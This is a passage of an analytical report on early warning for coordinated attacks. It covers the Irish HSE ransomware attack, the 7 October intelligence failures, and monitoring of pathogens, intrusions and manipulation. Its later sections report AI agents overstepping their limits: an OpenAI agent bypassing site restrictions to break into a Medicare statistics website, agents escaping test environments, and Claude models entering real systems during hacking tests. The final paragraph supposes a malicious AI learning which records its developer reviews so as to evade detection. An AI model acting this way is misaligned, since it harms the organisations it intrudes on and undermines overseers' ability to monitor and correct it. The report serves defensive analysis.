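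At the time of the attack, the HSE was more than a year into the COVID-19 pandemic. The case therefore shows what happens when two crises coincide without anyone coordinating them. The pandemic took people away from security. The HSE's information security manager was not doing the usual job because the vaccination system needed a security review. Interviewees also blamed the pandemic for delays in replacing old computer systems, and staff who had worked on the pandemic response told researchers that they were already tired when the attack came.

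But the pandemic doesn't explain most of the failure. The HSE's shortage of security staff predated it. A board that oversaw information security had stopped meeting in 2013, and internal auditors had found outdated software in 2018 and 2019. There were also too few warnings to overwhelm the HSE's team, which received a couple of emails from its supplier, replied to them and took the wrong steps. Adding more staff of the same kind might not have helped.

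The pandemic helped in one respect, because the HSE had become used to running a national crisis team. The team first met about the attack at 8:30 that morning, less than four hours after the IT department had declared a critical incident. The attack did not affect the vaccination system, because its designers had kept it separate from the rest of the network.

Patients felt the effects at once. Radiotherapy stopped at five centres, and the HSE arranged for urgent patients to go to private hospitals. The Stack, a trade publication, reports that 31 of the country's 54 acute hospitals cancelled services. Hospitals could still take X-rays, but staff couldn't look up old images or send new ones to another hospital. Some hospitals whose own computers were unharmed had trouble mainly because the HSE had cut off the national systems as a defence. Hospitals that still kept paper records were arguably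 best able to carry on.

The HSE had decrypted 47 per cent of its servers after a month and 94 per cent after two. Recovery would probably have taken much longer if the criminals had not released a working decryption tool within a week.

According to PwC, the HSE had planned for emergencies that bring in more patients, such as bad weather, pandemics, serious accidents and terrorism, but had assumed that its computers and buildings would keep working. A planned combination of outbreak and cyberattack would exploit this gap. It is unclear how much worse the coincidence of the pandemic and the attack made things in Ireland. The HSE told the Comptroller and Auditor General, who audited it, that many appointments had been cancelled because of COVID-19, and he found it difficult to separate those from the cancellations due to the attack.

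### The attack of 7 October 2023

On 7 October 2023, thousands of gunmen led by Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza, overran Israeli towns, army bases and a music festival. They killed about 1,200 people and took 250 hostage, according to *Israel's Military Lays Out Its Oct. 7 Hamas Attack Failures* (2025). They came by land, sea and air under cover of rocket fire, and soon knocked out many of the cameras and sensors along the border. As in Paris, the attackers combined fronts more than vectors, since gunmen did nearly all the harm.

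An Israeli military intelligence unit obtained a Hamas invasion plan, known as "Jericho Wall", and wrote it up in 2022, more than a year before the October 7 attack. Ynet's *IDF operations chief left in the dark on Hamas' Oct. 7 plan* reports this from a classified inquiry by the Israel Defense Forces (IDF). According to DW, the plan called for a surprise attack on the army division around Gaza and for taking hostages. Hamas had considered carrying out the plan as early as May 2021, when Israeli military intelligence did not yet know it existed.

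*Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) describes a sergeant in military intelligence who emailed senior officers days or weeks before the attack to warn that Hamas had practised the plan and knew how to carry it out. A lieutenant colonel dismissed the warnings, saying "It sounds imaginary to me." Many junior analysts and border sentries gave similar warnings.

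More signs appeared the night before the attack. JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct. 7 failures* puts the first at about 9 pm, nine and a half hours before the attack. The signs included preparations for rocket fire, fighters entering tunnels, and dozens of Israeli SIM cards becoming active in Gaza. Michigan Public (2025) reports that at 3:03 am, with about three and a half hours left, Israel's domestic security service, the Shin Bet, alerted other agencies to the SIM cards and said that, along with other signs, they could point to an attack.

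Ynet's *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* reports that intelligence officers received at least five signs and found a plausible explanation for each, mainly that similar things had happened before. Commanders discussed the situation three times that night without meaningfully changing the army's readiness, according to Israel National News' *Calls, warnings, and failure*. The Shin Bet sent a team south, but it was far too small. Military secretaries informed the offices of the prime minister and the defence minister but did not wake either man.

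Israel's leaders believed that Hamas did not want a war. The IDF's inquiry found that this belief led them to avoid actions that might have prevented the attack, according to DW. Hanauer and Connell blame leaders more than analysts. They argue that junior staff had already put the evidence together, but their superiors rejected their conclusion. They think Israel could probably have prevented or contained the conflict with the intelligence it already had.

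Some of the people who needed the evidence never received it. The general in charge of the operations division, which directs Israel's forces, had never heard of "Jericho Wall". Because he didn't know the plan, he had no reason to see the phones as its first step. He learned of the unusual activity in Gaza only at 2:30 am, according to Ynet, though All Israel News, summarising a later review, puts it at midnight. The Insider's *Eyes open, minds shut* notes that Israel also had no sources inside Hamas's assault units.

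Attacking in many places at once mattered more here than in the other cases. Israeli planners had expected a ground attack from up to eight points on the border, but Hamas had more than 60 routes, according to DW. A force that is ready for eight breaches and faces sixty has to leave most of them open, even if it understands exactly what is happening. With the sensors down, commanders also struggled to locate the breaches. The division guarding the border collapsed, which one of the IDF's four published core reports covers, according to Ynet. Survivors waited many hours for soldiers to reach them.

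The size of the attack also made its preparations easier to detect. An assault along 60 routes needs extensive training and many phones, and Israel saw both. But the added signals did little to warn Israel because Hamas had trained openly and often, so the preparations looked routine.

### Where the warnings failed

The four cases break down at different points between the signal and the response:

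| Case | First useful warning | Lead time | Main failure | What simultaneity added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo | Sarin in Matsumoto, June 1994 | Nearly 9 months | Acting | Confusion on the day; the biological weapons played no part |
| Ukraine | None that anyone noticed | None | Noticing | More customers without power, and operators without their tools |
| Ireland | Alerts on six servers, 7 May 2021 | 7 days | Understanding | Some staff diverted by the pandemic; the effect on care is unclear |
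| Hamas | The invasion plan, written up in 2022 | More than a year | Understanding, then acting | Far more breaches than the army had planned for |

The attackers' preparations in these cases never produced more signals than defenders could get through. Police took months over the soil samples, the HSE answered its emails, and Israeli commanders held three discussions in one night. The warnings failed because people misread them or didn't think they were strong enough to justify a major response. An attacker can't count on defenders reacting this way, but doesn't have to do anything to bring it about. The evidence for the overload argument comes from the execution phase, and the best example is the Hamas attack, where one army had to cover every breach.

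Lead time mattered less than one might expect. Ireland's Department of Health needed only a day of warning, while Israel had the plan for more than a year and did little with it. A long warning may even be easier to ignore, because the plan seems less realistic with each month that passes without an attack.

The cases also suggest that defenders should consider low-tech backups. Manual switches limited the damage in Ukraine, as did paper records in some Irish hospitals. Attackers could not reach these backups once the attack had begun, although the backups could not have warned anyone of it.

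### Signals that look clear afterwards

Investigators work backwards from an attack, so they collect the signals that pointed to it. The people on duty saw those signals mixed with others that pointed to something else or meant nothing. For example, the Shin Bet found that Hamas activated 45 SIM cards between the evening of 5 October and two hours before the attack. This is less damning than it looks, because a similar number had become active at the same time of year in 2022, when no attack followed.

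A calculation with invented numbers shows how reasonable people could dismiss such signs. Suppose a large attack is likely on one night in 5,000, or about once in 14 years, and each of the five signs is three times as likely on the night of an attack as on an ordinary night. One sign raises the chance of an attack to only about 3 in 5,000, so it is easy to explain away. If the signs are independent, all five together multiply the odds by 3⁵, or 243, which raises the chance to about 1 in 22.

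An officer who says "it's probably an exercise" is then right 21 times out of 22. But a 1 in 22 chance of an invasion is easily enough to justify waking a minister and moving troops. Explaining the signs one at a time hides this, because each is weak evidence alone. Israel Hayom's *The errors made by the IDF didn't begin on October 7* (2024) describes an intelligence officer who considered the signs together. When he heard about the SIM cards, he checked them against an "indicators and warnings model", a list of anomalies that suggest an enemy's intentions when they appear at the same time.

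The calculation's weak point is its assumption that the signs are independent. An ordinary exercise might also involve phones, tunnels and rocket launchers, so the five signs could easily appear together on a harmless night. If the whole set is only ten times as likely before an attack as on other nights, the chance of an attack is about 1 in 500. To tell which case applied, Israel's analysts needed to know how often the *combination* had occurred without an attack. An account of only the fatal night doesn't provide that frequency, however many signs it lists.

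Hindsight is less of a problem when somebody recognised the danger beforehand and left a record. Ireland is the best example, because Beaumont Hospital and the Department of Health read similar signs correctly before the ransomware ran, so the signs were clear enough for a competent team. The Israeli sergeant's email is also strong evidence, though it would be stronger if we knew how many equally confident warnings had turned out wrong. Newspapers reported on Aum's soil samples in January. Ukraine has no such record. SANS and E-ISAC reconstructed the months of access after the event, and nobody can say whether a normal security team would have noticed the intruders.

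The inquiries also have limits. The IDF investigated itself, and the later review summarised by All Israel News found that the first investigations had not examined "Jericho Wall". An external committee then examined how the military had handled the plan, but its mandate excluded the political leadership, according to Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'*. An inquiry with that mandate would tend to attribute the failure to the military.

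At the time of the attack, the HSE's risk register also listed a cyber incident as likely, with a probability of 75 per cent and a major impact. Its managers can't plausibly say that nobody saw such an attack coming, but the rating couldn't help the security team decide whether an alert on 7 May was the start of one.

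## Detection systems in use and the AI operations they have met

Daily monitoring services give a broader record of attacks than disaster inquiries, which cover the attacks that succeeded. In 2025 and 2026, these services began to encounter attacks that AI systems largely carried out themselves. Different organisations watch for each vector, starting at different points in a plot.

| Vector | What defenders watch | Who watches | Earliest warning |
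|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen | Orders for made-to-order DNA | DNA suppliers | Preparation phase |
| Pathogen | Sewage and travellers' nasal swabs | Public health agencies | After release |
| Intrusion | Logins, alerts and network traffic | The owner's security team or a hired firm | First entry, often in the preparation phase |
| Manipulation | Accounts that act together, and requests to AI systems | Platforms and AI companies | When the accounts open or the requests begin |

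### Disease

Companies that make DNA to order compare requested sequences with lists of dangerous ones, and many also check who the customer is. Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, found gaps in the screening software and worked with its makers to close them. The updated tools flagged about 97 per cent of the sequences that the researchers judged most likely to be dangerous. That figure applies only to screened orders, and in 2025 much of the world let suppliers decide whether to screen. Refusing an order also stops only that purchase, and nobody looks for the rest of the plot unless the supplier reports the order.

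After a release, health agencies depend on finding infected people. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention collects nasal swabs from volunteers arriving at American airports and samples wastewater from aircraft. Wegrzyn and colleagues (2022) reported that the airport programme was the first to detect the Omicron subvariants BA.2 in the US and BA.3 in North America. However, laboratories already had a test for SARS-CoV-2. To find an unfamiliar virus, they have to sequence whatever is in the sample, as Buterin proposes. Human viruses make up a tiny fraction of the genetic material in sewage, so many people must be infected before sequencing reveals a new one.

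Suppose, for example, that a programme in a city of a million people can recognise a new virus once 1 per cent of residents have caught it. If the outbreak starts with 10 people and the total doubles every four days, reaching 1 per cent takes about 40 days. If the laboratory then needs a week to process the sample, 3.4 per cent of residents will have been infected by the time the result is ready. A programme ten times as sensitive would give the warning 13 days earlier.

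Hospital doctors would probably be the first to notice a disease that makes people ill quickly. Once 1 per cent of a population of one million has been infected, if only one in fifty of those 10,000 people needs a hospital bed, doctors would see 200 patients with the same unexplained illness. Sequencing helps most when a pathogen spreads without causing noticeable symptoms, like the one in *AI 2027*.

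Sewage sampling is also more useful when the attacker combines vectors. The city group's hospital intrusion and false messages would make the outbreak harder for doctors to see, but neither would affect what flows into the sewers. A health agency that relies on hospital reports could then lose sight of the outbreak, while one that also samples sewage would still have evidence that the group hadn't tampered with.

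### Intrusions

Computer security has the best measurements of detection. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises more than 500,000 hours of investigations that Mandiant, Google's incident response business, carried out in 2025. The median time from entry to discovery was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. It was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who get themselves hired by foreign companies. Organisations found the first evidence themselves in 52 per cent of cases, up from 43 per cent, and heard from an outside party in the rest.

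These medians matter to an attacker who must keep one vector hidden while finishing another. Suppose the city group breaks into the hospital network 90 days before its pathogen is ready, and the risk of discovery is the same every day. The intrusion has about a 1 per cent chance of staying hidden until then if the median is 14 days, and a 60 per cent chance if it is 122 days.

The group's figure would probably be closer to 60 per cent than to 1 per cent. Ransomware gangs reveal themselves when they demand money, which lowers the overall median, whereas intruders waiting for a set date behave more like spies. Mandiant investigates only the intrusions that somebody discovers, so even 122 days may be too short for the quietest ones.

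Long stays also make it harder to link an intruder's actions. Kutscher notes that many organisations keep their records for 90 days, while intruders using one hidden program, BRICKSTORM, have stayed for nearly 400. An organisation that discovers such an intruder can no longer see how the intruder got in, and may not be able to tell what else the intruder reached. The median espionage intrusion lasts 122 days, so more than half outlast a 90-day record.

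At the other extreme, the defender may have almost no time between a minor warning and a serious one. Some criminals specialise in breaking in and then hand their access to a second group, such as a ransomware gang. The median time between the first break-in and the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools as it enters. Kutscher therefore advises security teams to treat routine malware alerts as urgent. This is sensible for a team with spare capacity, but it does little to help a team that already can't get through its alerts choose which to read.

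To hinder recovery, ransomware gangs have also begun to destroy backups and the systems that control them. A decryption tool like the one that helped Ireland's hospitals would be less useful to an organisation whose intruders had destroyed its data.

### Manipulation

Platforms and AI companies publish what they remove, but there is no median time to discovery comparable to Mandiant's. In its threat report for the first quarter of 2025, Meta reported removing three covert networks, from Iran, China and Romania. The Romanian network had 658 Facebook accounts. Meta said it caught all three before they built real audiences. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, published in October 2025, OpenAI reported disrupting more than 40 networks since February 2024, including some used for scams and hacking as well as propaganda.

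Such counts are hard to interpret because a company that removes three networks may have caught nearly all of them or very few, and a rising total could reflect better detection or more campaigns. Audience size is arguably a better measure than how long an account survives, since a fake account that nobody reads does no harm. But an audience figure from a quiet month is a poor guide to the audience in an emergency. During an outbreak, frightened residents would be looking for advice and a false message could spread widely within a day, so a platform that usually takes a few weeks to remove such networks would act too late.

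### Who can see all three

A DNA supplier, a hospital security team and a social media company have little reason to talk to one another. Monaghan and colleagues think a government should examine the threats together, even if it sets a separate threshold for action in each area. They distinguish *monitoring*, looking for signs analysts have already listed, from *discovery*, finding a pattern nobody has seen before. Detecting a new combination of vectors would mostly require discovery.

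Besides the Finnish analysts who collect odd reports in the prime minister's office, they describe experiments in three other countries:

- The Austrian military starts from what the country can't afford to lose, works out who might want to attack it and how, and derives new warning signs from that. It needs civilian experts to take part, because soldiers don't know what an unusual week looks like in a hospital.
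- US special operations forces want to collect signs that intelligence agencies have considered too minor to record, using their people posted around the world.
- The British defence ministry built a tool that scores activity in six areas, including infrastructure, the economy and the media. Analysts grade the level and the impact of influence in each area, multiply the two grades, and compare the results with a normal baseline.

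The British tool comes closest to combining weak signals from several vectors, but it uses open sources. Laboratory invoices and hospital login records are private, so the tool would probably detect the group's campaign only once the effects were public. The Finnish unit can receive private reports if someone in a ministry or company thinks an oddity is worth passing on. Both were experiments when the handbook appeared in 2019, and it gives no detection rate for any of the four.

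When an AI system is itself the attacker, governments depend even more on records kept by others. Somani and colleagues found no agreement on which signs would best warn of a loss of control. Detection relies on tests that developers run before release and on their monitoring afterwards, with little outside checking. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments consider making developers report incidents, protect whistleblowers and help track who is using large amounts of computing power.

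AI companies may also be unusually well placed to catch human plotters. If the city group used one AI service to plan its laboratory purchases, break into the hospital and write its false messages, a single company would hold traces of all three vectors under one account. No DNA supplier or hospital would see all three. The group could avoid leaving these traces by running an open model on its own machines, but it might have to accept a weaker model. *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on* (2026), by the security company Hacktron, reports a test in which the leading commercial models adapted a known attack to a new target within hours, while the open models it tried failed. Hacktron expects that gap to narrow, which would reduce what AI companies can see.

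### The espionage campaign of 2025

In September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent, and concluded from its own records that a group sponsored by the Chinese state was using it to break into organisations abroad. It published the case that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them.

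Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion. Most of the plots in Dahl's collection came to light because someone talked, and here fewer people could have done so. But the attackers left traces of the whole campaign with Anthropic, which had good reason to stop them.

Anthropic's inquiry took ten days, during which it closed accounts as it found them, told affected organisations and worked with the authorities. The public learned of the campaign about two months after the first suspicion. The ten days cover the time taken to map the campaign and exclude any earlier period when the intruders went unnoticed. Ten days is still fast for connecting attacks on 30 organisations in several industries. If each target had investigated alone, they might never have realised that they faced the same attacker.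 Linkage was high because the attacker used the same supplier for everything, like the plotters in the earlier example who bought all their equipment from one shop.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. For an internal test, OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine. When the site rejected some of its requests, the agent bypassed the restrictions.

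Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. The last date in this table comes from Jose and Thomas's *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (2026).

| Event | Date in Australia | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks in | 19 June | |
| OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | 12 August | 54 days |
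| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 10 September | 29 days |
| Staff at Services Australia see the email | 11 September | 36 hours |
| They confirm that the flaw is real | 15 September | 4 days |
| The prime minister's office and the national cyber coordinator hear of it | 19 September | 4 days |
| The government tells the public | 24 September | 5 days |

OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to notice the breach and another four to tell the agency. It found the breach while searching billions of past test and training runs for misbehaviour. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* (2026), the company attributed the four-week gap to "validating and investigating the facts". Checking first avoids false alarms, but the government could have done some of the checking itself, since Services Australia confirmed the flaw within five days of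 the email.

The email went to a public address for reporting security flaws, which staff check once a day, rather than to Services Australia's round-the-clock security centre. The urgent warning therefore waited a day and a half.

That delay was much shorter than the earlier ones. Services Australia did not detect the intrusion on its own, and might still not know about it if OpenAI had said nothing. Jose and Thomas report that the government's investigation would examine why the agency missed it. The harm appears to have been minor, since the site holds totals rather than patients' records and OpenAI's review found no sign that the agent had seen personal information.

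The discovery led to others. OpenAI's review found activity involving several Australian government websites, and TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) names three more organisations that may have been affected, two of them run by state governments. Those three had no obvious way to connect their own odd traffic with Medicare's, but OpenAI could because its agents had produced all of it.

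### Break-ins during security tests

Other AI companies had similar incidents that year. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, from September 2026, covers four cases in which its Claude models entered real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic disclosed them between 30 July and 9 September. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and found no attempt to conceal what they had done. Google and Meta also disclosed break-ins by their own models. According to ITPro, OpenAI admitted in July that its agents had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

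In these cases, the company running the test is often a defender's best source of warning, because it knows what the model was doing and when. But it also has reasons to delay, such as embarrassment, legal risk and an honest wish to be certain. A rule that timed reporting from when the developer first suspected a break-in would separate the time taken to notice it from the time taken to report it. Public accounts often combine the two, which makes it hard to tell whether better monitoring or faster reporting would help more. In the Medicare case, telling the agency on the day of discovery would have cut the delay only from 83 days to 54.

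### The PHP emergency

Defenders had the warning first in the October 2026 incident involving PHP2Shell, a pair of critical flaws in PHP that could let a stranger run commands on a web server. PHP is the programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. The security company Calif reported the problem to the PHP developers on 11 August after an audit. According to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* (2026), researchers used an AI model but a person decided where to look. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause on the same day.

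The developers prepared a fix and planned to publish it on 22 October. The secret held for ten weeks and then came apart within a day. Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) gives the sequence, in Coordinated Universal Time:

- On 20 October at about 15:00, the flaws' reference numbers began to spread online, along with false claims about their severity.
- At 19:30 the PHP project announced that it would bring the release forward by a day.
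- At about 20:00 Calif published a video of a working attack by mistake. It deleted the video, but copies were already circulating.
- On 21 October at 07:41, the security company Chainguard released software containing the fix, more than six hours before the agreed time. Attackers could now study the fix before most users could install it.
- At 14:00 the official release was due.

This may not have been the first leak. TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026) reports that on 17 October an attacker tried to use the flaws against one of the decoy servers Amazon runs to attract attackers. Amazon could not tell how the attacker had learned of the flaws. A secret shared among many software distributors can leak through any of them, much as a plot can leak through any of its members.

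Defenders responded quickly. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes mass patching around the world. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations that couldn't install the fix to take their systems offline, and London's Metropolitan Police and some Dutch government services did so. Australia's cyber agency took down the website that carried its own advice on the flaws, ITPro reports. Shutting down services protects systems but also causes some of the disruption an attacker could have caused. For example, if an outbreak had begun that week, residents might have been unable to reach official health pages.

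Patching was much more uneven than the headlines suggested. IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't* (2026) tracked 87,865 websites that had not shown a fixed version by the day after the release. Where a hosting company updates PHP for its customers, 96 per cent of the sites had the fix within two days. On cloud servers, where each owner installs updates, only 13 per cent had it within two days and 23 per cent after two weeks. Some owners may have installed a fix that doesn't change the visible version number, so the true figure is probably somewhat higher.

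The difference came from how many people had to act. One engineer at a hosting company can update thousands of sites, but when sites have separate owners, each owner has to read the warning, understand it and find the time. Most of the slow sites were already behind, so overload is not the obvious explanation for their delay. On 22 October, before owners had had much chance to respond, two thirds of the cloud sites that IPinfo tracked were running a version at least four releases old.

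### Whether the alarm was false

*PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) examines whether October was a real emergency or an overreaction. About three weeks after the fix, ITPro reported millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins. Hacktron describes the most serious campaign, in which intruders took control of 24 firewalls in four countries, including two firewalls belonging to an organisation linked to the US government.

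Patching does not explain the low number of victims well. @IT's *PHPの重大欠陥「PHP2Shell」 4600万台中2900万台がいまだに脆弱* (2026) cites a count by the security company Censys, in which 29 million of about 46 million servers were still vulnerable two weeks after the fix. Attackers mostly failed because an attack that works on one server often fails on the next, so they had to adapt it each time. In one case Kaspersky, another security company, found that attackers had identified about 19,000 devices and selected 240 of them as targets.

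Patching may still have mattered more than the totals suggest. The owners of the most valuable systems were probably among the quickest to respond, so attackers who studied those systems in November would have found them already patched. The warning was not strictly a false alarm, because real attackers used the flaws. But people who worked through the night and then saw little happen may respond more slowly next time, as American commanders did before Pearl Harbor. They were soon asked to patch again. Cybernews' *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (2026) reports that PHP scheduled another set of critical fixes for 19 November, when more than half of the exposed servers still lacked the October fixes.

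The response also looks less quick if it is timed from the first warning. A developer working for the PHP Foundation found signs of one of the flaws in 2024, according to @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない* (2026). Nobody had shown how to attack it, the proposed repairs risked breaking existing programs, and the developers couldn't agree on one. The foundation later called this a structural failure and began changing its rules so that a majority could decide. Calif's report, two years after the first warning, succeeded because it included a demonstration, and the fix still took another 71 days. Requiring a demonstration would be a demanding standard for evidence of a pathogen or a coup.

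### Attackers' speed and defenders' capacity

AI helped defenders find the PHP flaws before any known attack used them, but it is also producing far more warnings than people are used to. IPinfo reports that the US National Vulnerability Database published more than 17,000 new flaws a month in October and November 2026, up from an average of about 4,000 a month in 2025. An organisation that spent ten minutes deciding whether each flaw affected it would need about 18 full-time staff for the work, compared with four at the 2025 rate.

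Most organisations use software to discard the irrelevant ones, so few would need 18 people. The small teams that write the fixes cannot do this. @IT reports that since July the PHP security team had published 15 flaws and dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. The proportion of such reports is close to the 86 per cent rate of false alarms in the experiment on simulated logins, where people took longer over each alarm. AI tools helped the team check reports and reproduce attacks, but people still decided what to change.

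Patching can itself disrupt systems. In November, according to IPinfo, the US Director of National Intelligence said that patching had kept some systems from restarting during a days-long outage of the National Security Agency's internal network. A defender who uses AI to install every fix at once could cause the kind of failure an attacker wants.

There is some evidence that AI makes attackers faster, but it is inconsistent. Kutscher estimates that attackers in 2025 began using a flaw an average of seven days *before* its fix came out, yet attributes the vast majority of that year's successful intrusions to ordinary human and organisational failures. The hand-off time fell to 22 seconds because criminals organised themselves better. Hacktron notes that investigators of the firewall campaign found signs of AI-assisted tools but no direct evidence that AI had written the attack. The clearest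 examples of AI speeding up attackers are the espionage case Anthropic reported and the laboratory test in which commercial models adapted an attack within hours.

AI probably speeds up attacks more than it speeds up the response to them. An attacker can use a new tool within hours. Defenders can find flaws and sort alerts at a similar speed, but they then have to wait for a maintainer to agree to a change, an owner to install it or an official to open an email. These delays can be avoided. Managed hosting companies updated 96 per cent of their customers' sites in two days because the customers had already given them permission.

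### One vector at a time

Every operation in this recent record was a computer intrusion. Nobody released a pathogen alongside the espionage campaign, and investigators reported no propaganda network exploiting the PHP scare in a coordinated way. These events therefore show how quickly defenders can work within one vector, but not whether finding an intrusion would have led investigators to a laboratory where a pathogen was being made.

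The week of the PHP release is the closest thing to a test of overload. Hacktron counts five major security incidents that became public between 16 and 23 October, including flaws in the widely used programs GitLab and Plex. The incidents had no common author, but many of the same administrators had to deal with them. PHP's *News Archive* shows that, as one knock-on effect, the project had to rebuild its Windows packages within days of the main fix because a third-party component had a separate flaw. Doctors, epidemiologists and election officials were not involved. A multi-vector campaign would have needed their attention too, and would have brought more of the decisions to the same few ministers.

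The Medicare dates suggest how long it might take to bring together evidence from separate vectors. The warning took nine days to get from one agency's inbox to the national cyber coordinator, even though the sender had explained what it meant. Suppose reports from a DNA supplier, a hospital and a social media company each have an even chance of reaching a central office within nine days, independently of one another. By then, the office would have all three in one case out of eight, and at least two in half of cases. Two might be enough to raise suspicion, if the office recognised that they were connected.

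The attackers were also easier to catch than a careful, malicious AI would be. The Medicare agent was looking for figures on medical spending, and the Claude models believed, or had been told, that they were taking a test. Even so, OpenAI took 54 days to notice an agent it was running on its own computers. An AI that meant to do harm and had learned which records its developer reviews would presumably take longer to find.
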